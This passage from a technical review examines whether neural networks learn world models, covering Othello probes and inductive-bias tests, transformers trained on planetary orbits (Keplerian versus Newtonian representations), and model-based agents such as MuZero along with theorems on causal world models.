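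For each task, the experimenters assign 0 or 1 at random to every board. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 move lists labelled in this way, then record its answers for other move lists. They repeat this with 100 different random assignments. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after move list $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the answer given by the copy that was fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The first measure, respecting state, is how often two move lists that lead to the same board receive the same answer:

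$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

The second, distinguishing state, is how often move lists that lead to different boards receive different answers:

$$D_{\text{state}} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Both measures are necessary. A network that always output 0 would respect state perfectly, since identical boards would get the same output, but it would not distinguish different boards. Random outputs would distinguish different boards as well as possible, but they would also differ between identical boards. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

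The paper applies the test to Othello and to a much simpler "lattice", in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions and can't step off either end. (It also applies a version to planetary orbits.) These are the scores for the transformer and for an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time:

| Network | Lattice (5 positions): respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
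|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On the lattice, scores were high with only two or three positions and fell as positions were added. The transformer did consistently worse than the recurrent and related networks. On Othello, the pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but pretraining made it no better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and worse at distinguishing different boards.

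This result is surprising because the activations of networks of this kind contain the board almost perfectly. The random labels may partly explain it. A network that stores a board as 64 separate squares will tend to give the same answer for two boards that differ by one disc. This tendency is usually sensible, but with random labels it lowers the score for distinguishing state. It can't explain the score for respecting state, because a network that generalised from the board alone would give identical boards identical answers. However, the activations also carry traces of the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on only 100 examples can make the network's answers depend on those traces.

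The Othello test was also narrow, because its scores concern only the early game. The experimenters used 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of one another, so that networks could not succeed merely by checking which moves a list contained.

Pretraining helped more with other new tasks in the same paper. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%. Pretraining also helped with two other properties of the board, including which half held more black discs. So pretraining had given the network reusable information about the board, at least for tasks in which similar boards usually have similar answers.

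### Boards with the same legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* proposes that the networks were generalising from the set of legal next moves rather than from the board. To test this, the paper divides pairs of different boards into those that allow the same moves and those that don't. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. All five kinds of network scored higher when the legal moves differed, both in Othello and on the lattice.

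The networks therefore tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, but this explains very little of the transformer's poor overall score of 0.624. That score is almost identical to the score for pairs of boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can have made up only about 1% of the test. The transformer also confused many boards that call for different predictions.

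A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, the wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Some agreement is to be expected, because many discs don't affect which moves are legal. The result would be stronger if the networks' wrong boards matched the true board's legal moves more often than boards with the same number of randomly placed errors.

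### Why the network represents discs that don't matter yet

Why does the network represent a disc that has no effect on the next move? A recurrent network has to carry the disc's colour forward in case it matters later, but a transformer has access to the whole move list at every prediction, so it could compute the colour only when needed.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) answers this by tracing how the training signal reaches the activations. Suppose that, after move 20, the disc on D3 does not affect move 21 but will help decide move 25. There are three ways training could lead the network to represent D3 at this point.

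The first is direct learning, in which the loss on move 21 changes the weights so that the activations after move 20 predict that move better. The disc on D3 is irrelevant to that prediction, so direct learning doesn't train the network to represent it.

In pre-caching, the network computes something at one move because it helps predict a later one. When the network predicts move 25, it can use the activations from move 20 through attention. If those activations already include the colour of D3, the prediction may improve, so the loss on move 25 can train the network to compute the colour at move 20.

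Circuit sharing is possible because a transformer applies the same weights at every point in the list. The network learns to compute D3's colour because D3 affects the next move in other positions. The same weights then compute that colour after move 20 too, whether or not it is useful.

The gradient, which is the signal that tells the training algorithm how to change each weight, is exactly the sum of these three parts:

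$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss and $\theta$ the weights. To measure the parts of the gradient, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer Othello transformer and fitted linear probes for the squares. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights, on the same games in the same order. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved a square's feature towards its final form, and added up the results. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the disc's owner would change the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise.

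| Source of the feature | Useful squares (95% interval) | Useless squares (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the effect of direct learning is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. Pre-caching contributes a little, and circuit sharing appears to contribute more. Much of the network's knowledge of irrelevant discs therefore seems to be a by-product of using the same weights everywhere, and only a little seems to come from helping later predictions. The three effects combined are clearly weaker than for useful squares, and probes were less accurate on useless squares in every layer, especially the later ones.

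This explains both sets of findings. The network represents most of the board, as the early studies found, but it best represents the discs that affect the next move, which is why boards with the same legal moves tend to merge. The measurements come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, so the exact figures are uncertain. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-caching signal entirely in a separate run, the network represented the board much less well. It also predicted moves less well, so the loss of board information may partly reflect poorer learning in general.

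### Changing the rules and breaking them

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mixture of two games to study how it handles the rules themselves. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same rule for legal moves as standard Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both NoMidFlip and standard Othello but lead to different boards.

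The networks represented the board in much the same way for both games. A probe direction learned from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as one learned from that game itself. The representations differed mainly on squares where the two games were likely to disagree. In another mixture, both games followed the ordinary rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. A single rotation of the activations turned one game's representation into the other's, so the network had learned a structure that did not depend on the names.

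Chawla and colleagues also found a small set of components in layers 4 and 5 that determines which game's rules the network applies. They tested these components on move lists that were legal in both games, and measured only the probability given to next moves that were legal in just one. Ordinary Othello's share of this probability was 48%, and changing the components' activations could raise it to 68% or lower it to 1%. The components track which of the two games is being played, which is itself a hidden state of the source, and they select that game's rules without describing them. They are still the closest thing to a feature for a law that has been found inside these networks.

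A third variant, DelFlank, removes flanked discs and has a different rule for legal moves. Random DelFlank games soon contain a move that would be illegal in ordinary Othello. After about twelve moves, fewer than one in 20 million would be legal in both games. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network a list of moves that was legal in both, probes in layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Both boards were possible, but keeping track of the DelFlank board as well would have helped the network very little in training.

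Illegal moves provide another test, because Othello-GPT's training data contained none. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones of three kinds: a move to an occupied square, a move that flanks nothing, and a move that would be legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was 78% accurate.

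They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and flags a move when the steps after it become unusually short. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or about 75% with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The method works best for moves that flank nothing, perhaps because they flip no discs and so leave more board features unchanged. If so, it detects a consequence of breaking the rule, not a representation of the rule. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses any of these signals.

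### State, functional property and law

There is good reason to think that the board features in networks trained on random games accurately represent the hidden state, but the kind of game matters. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on championship games, which accepted a next move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Strong players reach only a narrow range of positions, and within that range the network could do well without basing its predictions on the board alone.

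The functional property affects how the network represents the state more than whether it does. It explains why the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and why it is most reliable about discs that affect the next move. Anyone reading the board with a probe should trust it less for a disc that doesn't currently affect the next move, even if the probe's average accuracy is 99%.

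None of this work shows that a network has learned the rules in a general form, and the rule neurons suggest that much of what it has learned is specific to particular places on the board. Leaving out the C5 opening does not settle this, because games with other openings contain the same local patterns. A better test would remove from the training data every game in which, for example, a line of three flanked discs makes a move legal at one edge square. A network with a general rule should still recognise the move there, while one that relies on separate local rules should miss it.

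## Planetary orbits: Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Unlike Othello, which has one set of rules however a network encodes them, a planet's motion has two well-known descriptions. Either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law of gravitation is enough to predict where the planet will be next.

In Johannes Kepler's description, from the early seventeenth century, a planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is nearer the sun. Someone with a record of past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Isaac Newton's description, from 1687, concerns a single instant. The sun pulls on the planet with a force

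$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the sun's mass, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration. If observations are a short time $\Delta t$ apart, the two latest positions and this acceleration give the next position:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

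Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at observation $t$, and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms extend the path in a straight line at the current speed, and the last term bends it towards the sun.

For example, a planet might orbit the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units that make $GM$ equal to 1, and be observed every 0.2 units of time. At the previous observation it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199). Fitting a circle to the past positions and moving the planet along it by the same angle as before gives the same answer to three decimal places.

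Kepler's ellipse follows from Newton's law, so the two descriptions give the same predictions for a single planet that nothing else disturbs. They differ if something interferes, such as a collision that knocks the planet off course. The earlier positions then lie on an ellipse the planet has left, but the force formula still works once two positions from after the collision are known.

### Accurate positions, wrong forces

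*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether a network trained to predict orbits has also learned Newton's force of gravity. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. The data came to 20 billion tokens (the units a network reads and predicts), and they used it to train a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

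The predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between most observations. The published errors imply that repeating the last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average. Still, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

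The experimenters then applied the inductive bias probe, the fine-tuning test they also used on Othello. The small new tasks were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The network also predicted force vectors in our own solar system poorly after fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces.

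For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds candidate formulas from a given set of operations, scores them on accuracy and simplicity, and keeps modifying the best ones. The program could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each:

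| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\dfrac{1.45+\sin\big(1/\sin(r-0.24)\big)}{m_2+1/r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, the experimenters replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It based each prediction on the two most similar training cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

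The paper concludes that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes too far, because all the predictions came from the same fine-tuned network and the samples were random draws from the same test set. One would expect five unrelated formulas if no short formula fits the predictions well.

Force was also an awkward target, and acceleration would have been fairer. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is harder to accelerate by the same factor, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The simulated planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, so much of the variation in force came from mass, which the positions barely reveal. Training on positions therefore didn't require the network to represent mass. The experimenters partly compensated by including two observations from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network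 then had to memorise something about each planet as well as apply a law.

This doesn't explain the whole failure. The experimenters also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions should reveal those masses. Symbolic regression then gave $m_1/e^{r}$, which correctly falls with distance but is still not Newton's law.

### Positions cut into tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experimenters had divided each axis, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Each token begins training as a random list of numbers, so the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, just as Othello-GPT started with none that C4 is next to B4.

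Liu and colleagues searched the published network for a direction in its token vectors that matched each coordinate. The best linear map had an R² of only about 0.86. When they passed a circular orbit through it, the circle broke up into four blurred clouds, one for each quarter, with little order inside them.

They studied the problem further by training small networks on sine waves cut into bins. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error of the map followed

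$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In tests at the original scale, reducing the bins from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map, but using longer token vectors did not help. Fewer bins also make the positions coarser, so the best number balances the quality of the map against the precision of the positions.

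Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because calculating the force requires the distance, which in turn requires the positions. This is probably too strong, since the map describes only the vectors that enter the network. A network that predicts positions so accurately must recover them precisely somewhere, perhaps in a later layer or in a nonlinear form. The poor map makes the force harder to learn, but it doesn't show that the force is absent.

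Their own solution was to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulate when the network continues from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to past positions during training greatly reduced this problem. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best token-based ones at every training set size tested.

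### Two past positions or a hundred

Neither change made the network represent the force precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. They trained networks on simulations of a single planet around a fixed sun, with $GM$ set to 1 and 100 positions recorded 0.2 time units apart. They then fitted linear probes at many places inside each network and reported the best R² for each quantity:

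| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The force scores cover the force's strength and its two components. The ellipse scores cover the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards where the planet is closest to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits. Between these two context lengths, the ellipse scores rose steadily and the force scores fell.

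Liu and colleagues conclude that a network given a short history becomes Newtonian and one given a long history becomes Keplerian. They attribute the Keplerian network's better predictions to the ellipse, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. The data may also have helped. The slowest planets take about 18 time units to complete an orbit and each record lasts about 20, so by the end of a record the network has seen almost every planet complete an orbit. It could partly rely on where the planet was at the same point in its previous orbit.

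The ellipse features describe real properties of an orbit (its size, shape and orientation), and the network tracks them closely. These properties belong to the hidden state, because once the sun's mass is fixed, the planet's position and velocity at any moment determine the whole ellipse. But the features do not include the law that makes the path an ellipse.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu accepts this and calls the Keplerian model valid. People can predict the flight of a ball by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations. The paper instead lists the absence of a Newtonian model as a failure to be fixed. The commentary seems right if the aim is to predict undisturbed orbits, but a scientist hoping to discover gravity could reasonably be disappointed.

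The scores around 0.9 are a warning that a mechanism can be partly decodable without being the one the network uses. A researcher who probed the long-history network only for force would decode it fairly well and might conclude that the network predicts orbits by calculating gravity. Probing for the ellipse as well reveals a more accurate candidate.

### What a probe for force can prove

Even a score of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it seems. Because $GM$ was 1 in every simulation, the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A layer with many nonlinear units computes many functions of that position, whether or not its task needs them, and a linear probe may be able to combine them into a good approximation of the force.

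One way to check is to run the same probe on an untrained network, but Liu and colleagues report no such control. It matters because even an untrained network can score highly. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) gave pendulum videos to six untrained networks and searched for polynomial functions of their activations that stayed nearly constant during each swing. These functions correlated with the pendulum's energy at up to 0.908, compared with 0.967 to 0.975 for three trained networks. Polynomials are more flexible than linear probes, so these figures don't carry over directly to orbits.

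Accurate prediction alone can also make the force decodable. When the steps are short, rearranging the formula at the start of this section shows that the acceleration is proportional to $\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}$. A layer that holds the two latest positions and a good prediction of the next one therefore contains the force in linear form, however the network made that prediction.

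Some steps in this dataset are long. The tightest and most elongated orbits bring the planet within 0.1 of the sun, where its acceleration is 100. Applying the formula once would move the planet about 4 units, although the whole orbit is 1 unit long. A network that predicts such passages well can't be applying the force once per observation. It might take several smaller steps internally or use another method. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a study of a simple oscillator in which transformers computed the matrix exponential, which converts the current state into the state a fixed time later without intermediate steps.

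Liu and colleagues did not intervene on their networks' activations. One could change the force feature in the two-point network and check whether the predicted position shifts by the corresponding amount, or change the ellipse features in the long-history network and check whether the prediction moves to the new ellipse. Until someone runs these tests, "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" describe what researchers can read from the networks, which may not be what the networks use to make predictions.

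Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, intervened in this way on networks that predict the next state of physical systems, including an orbit under gravity. They tested the orbit's energy, which determines the length of its ellipse when the masses are fixed, so this was in effect a test of a Keplerian feature. A linear probe decoded the energy with an R² of 0.80. But when they replaced its value with one from another orbit, the resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of only −0.02 with the change in energy.

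So a network can carry this information without using it to predict the next state. The result doesn't show what the long-history network does, because Liao and Cao gave their orbit network the full current state, so it didn't have to fit a curve to past positions. They also edited only one direction, and other copies of the information could have kept the prediction stable.

In Bao's pendulum study, the trained networks' energy-like quantity drifted when they kept predicting without further video. Pushing it back towards its starting value at every step reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three networks, while random constraints of the same kind usually increased the error. This suggests that the quantity matters to the networks' predictions, but the effect was small, and in one network several of the 20 random constraints worked better.

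### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the 109-million-parameter network in the original experiment had represented the force, and that fine-tuning destroyed the representation. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On new systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from the sun were also harder to decode from the units that had changed most.

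This is good evidence that fine-tuning on narrow data can damage what a network has learned, so a poor result afterwards doesn't show that the network never learned it. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, lower than the force score of the network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's predictions, the best formula contained a $1/r^2$ term, but also a sine term with no physical meaning.

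The comparison also seems uneven. The probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories with stars of different masses, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues blame this lack of variety for the damage. Their explanation fits the original test on our solar system, which has only one star, but not the five wrong formulas, since the fine-tuning data for those came from thousands of systems whose stars varied in mass.

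The two findings are compatible. The unchanged network may contain a rough version of the force, but it probably also contains rough versions of many other functions of position and velocity. When it learns a new task from a few examples, it may not rely on the force any more than on other patterns.

### Orbits that are not ellipses

Every orbit in both datasets was an ellipse, so a network with a long history could have reached the lowest possible loss by fitting ellipses perfectly, without computing the force. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time. In the larger dataset, the planets had no effect on one another, and the program placed each one by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at a given time.

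Keyon Vafa, who worked on the original experiment, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas had the advantage of extending to new tasks. The network had trained on only the one task.

Cutting the history to two positions makes curve fitting harder but still possible, because two positions a known time apart determine the ellipse when $GM$ is fixed. This may be why the ellipse remained partly decodable. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks instead, because a geometric method that works for planets fails for chaotic motion. Changing what the network has to predict may also help. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) reports experiments with abstract states and actions, not orbits, in which networks applied general rules, such as "a step right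 undoes a step left", far more reliably if training hid the intermediate states.

An obvious test for orbits is to simulate several planets heavy enough to pull one another off course. No fixed ellipse would describe their paths for long, so a network would need information about how strongly each planet pulls on the others. Giving a single planet a sudden push would be a less decisive test, because the planet would settle into a new ellipse that the network could fit.

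## Agents that plan: when goals require an accurate model of the world

The networks in the previous sections only had to predict what came next. An agent also chooses actions, and it can plan by using a model of the world to compare the consequences of different actions. The model can have many errors and still rank the actions correctly.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, so a turn is worth 5 on average. A model in which every turn pays exactly 5 is wrong about every turn but gives the right average. An agent using it to decide whether to pay 4 for a turn would choose correctly. If the prize rises from 10 to 20, a turn becomes worth 10, but the model still gives 5 because it has no separate winning outcome whose prize could go up. An agent relying on it would wrongly refuse to pay 8 for a turn. The model would also mislead an agent that needed at least 8 from one turn to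 settle a debt, because it gives no chance of success when the true chance is one half.

### Value equivalence

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, researchers usually describe an environment as a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected total reward from following it from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less.

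Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study models that are accurate only about values. Their definition uses this quantity:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for chosen sets of policies and functions if both give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. In the gamble, $v$ is 10 for winning, 0 for losing and 5 for the model's single outcome. Raising the first prize adds a second function, for which the model's result no longer matches the environment's.

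Each added function can rule out more models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true environment is left. To see why, let $v$ be 1 in one state and 0 in all others. Its expected value is then the probability of reaching that state, so a model that gives the correct expected value for every such function has all the transition probabilities right.

Grimm and colleagues concentrate on a weaker condition, proper value equivalence, which requires only that each policy have the same value in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition, even when it must hold for every policy. If part of the state, such as the background of a video game, has no effect on values, the model can give it any behaviour. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid divided into four rooms. A model that met the condition contained many diagonal moves that were impossible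 in the real grid, but the errors balanced out and every policy kept its correct value.

An agent can still plan well with such a model. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right value to every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. The guarantee holds only for the rewards used to define the values, so if the rewards change, the best policy in the model may not be the best in the environment.

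### MuZero

MuZero is a game-playing agent from DeepMind with a model of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as images of the screen, into an internal state $s^0$. Given an internal state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the reward and the next internal state. From any internal state, $f$ predicts which actions are promising ($p$) and how much future reward to expect ($v$). To choose an action, MuZero simulates many sequences of actions with this model, simulating more often those to which $p$ gives a high probability.

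For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs the model through the same actions for five steps and compares its predictions with what happened:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\right]$$

The targets are the reward received ($u$), the result of the game or an estimate of it from later rewards ($z$), and the move probabilities from the search ($\pi$). The loss also includes a small penalty on large weights. No term compares the internal state with the true board or requires the network to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

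MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero planned with the actual rules. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. The Go results are also evidence about how accurate MuZero's learned model was, because MuZero still did as well as AlphaZero with its perfect model when given ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. The Atari scores are weaker evidence, because extra search helped much less in those games and the agent played well with almost none.

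Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's loss bounds the model's error in proper value equivalence. But this bound applies only to the policy MuZero is currently following, while their guarantee about planning requires the model to give correct values for every deterministic policy. When they also trained the model to predict the values of policies the agent had followed earlier, the agent's median Atari score improved slightly.

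### What MuZero's model learned

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small versions of MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity. At the start of training, the function $h$ mapped nearly all states to one small region of the agent's four-dimensional internal space. By the end, the states formed a curved sheet that largely preserved the layout of positions and velocities, although training had stretched some parts and squeezed others. States with similar values lay close together.

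The evidence does not fully support De Vries and colleagues' conclusion that MuZero recovers essential parts of the dynamics from reward alone. In MountainCar, the network received the car's state as input, so it only had to preserve this information, not discover it. States a few moves apart also usually have similar values, so the layout of the network's internal representation could reflect either the dynamics or the values.

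They also traced the same successful run in two ways, either passing each real state through $h$ or passing only the starting state through $h$ and then applying $g$ repeatedly with the same actions. The two paths should coincide if the internal state represents the car's condition, but they ended up in different regions of the space. MuZero's loss permits this because it only requires both paths to give the right rewards, values and moves. A probe trained on states the agent has observed might therefore be inaccurate on states the agent reaches while planning.

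In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts values. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave. The model was accurate over a few steps of the agent's own play, but its error grew with the number of steps, even for sequences no longer than those used in training. The error was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

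This matters for planning because an agent plans to find something better than what it already does. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents followed later. A search using such a model could easily miss a good policy.

He and colleagues then ran the search without the agent's learned preferences for certain moves. In Cart Pole this worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When they restored the preferences, the agent did better with planning than without it in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. So besides saving time, the preferences keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

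The free-search test was harsh because it replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with long runs of random actions, up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, though training used only 10 steps. The agents were also far smaller than the one that played Go. But the measurements over short sequences don't depend on the free-search test, and they suggest that training taught the model to predict values accurately mainly along the paths the agent already took.

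### Coping with changes to the environment

MuZero has a fixed goal in a fixed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent needs much more knowledge if it has to keep making good decisions when the environment changes.

The environment in the proof is a causal network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agent may observe only some of the variables. It makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best policy. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture of interventions applies one with some probability and another otherwise.

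If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal network for all the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly. The only exceptions are environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate network, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

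The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a factory's records might show that an alarm is sounding 60% of the time overall, and 80% of the time when a certain valve is open. The open valve might trigger the alarm, or the alarm system might open the valve. The records fit both arrangements, just as mess3 sequences fit two different machines. An agent that can see neither the valve nor the alarm has to guess whether the alarm is sounding, and gains 1 point if it is right.

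Now someone opens the valve by hand with probability $q$, and otherwise disconnects the alarm. If the valve triggers the alarm, the alarm sounds with probability $0.8q$, so the agent should guess "sounding" only if $q$ is above 0.625. If the alarm opens the valve, opening the valve by hand doesn't affect the alarm. The alarm then sounds with probability $0.6q$, so the agent should guess "sounding" only if $q$ is above 0.833. We can therefore infer both the direction of the arrow and the probability from the value of $q$ at which the agent switches its guess. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 could switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375 in the first arrangement, so our estimate of the 80% figure would be between 78% and 82%.

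The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This excludes most games and robots, though according to the paper the result should extend to them. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Knowing the intervention makes the agent's task easier, so the theorem also applies to an agent that succeeds without this knowledge.

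The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. This is plausible, but the theorem requires success under interventions on every relevant variable, which no real doctor or AI system achieves. The theorem also describes what a robust agent must have learned, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data can't show whether the valve triggers the alarm or the reverse, more training on the same data won't help.

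### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

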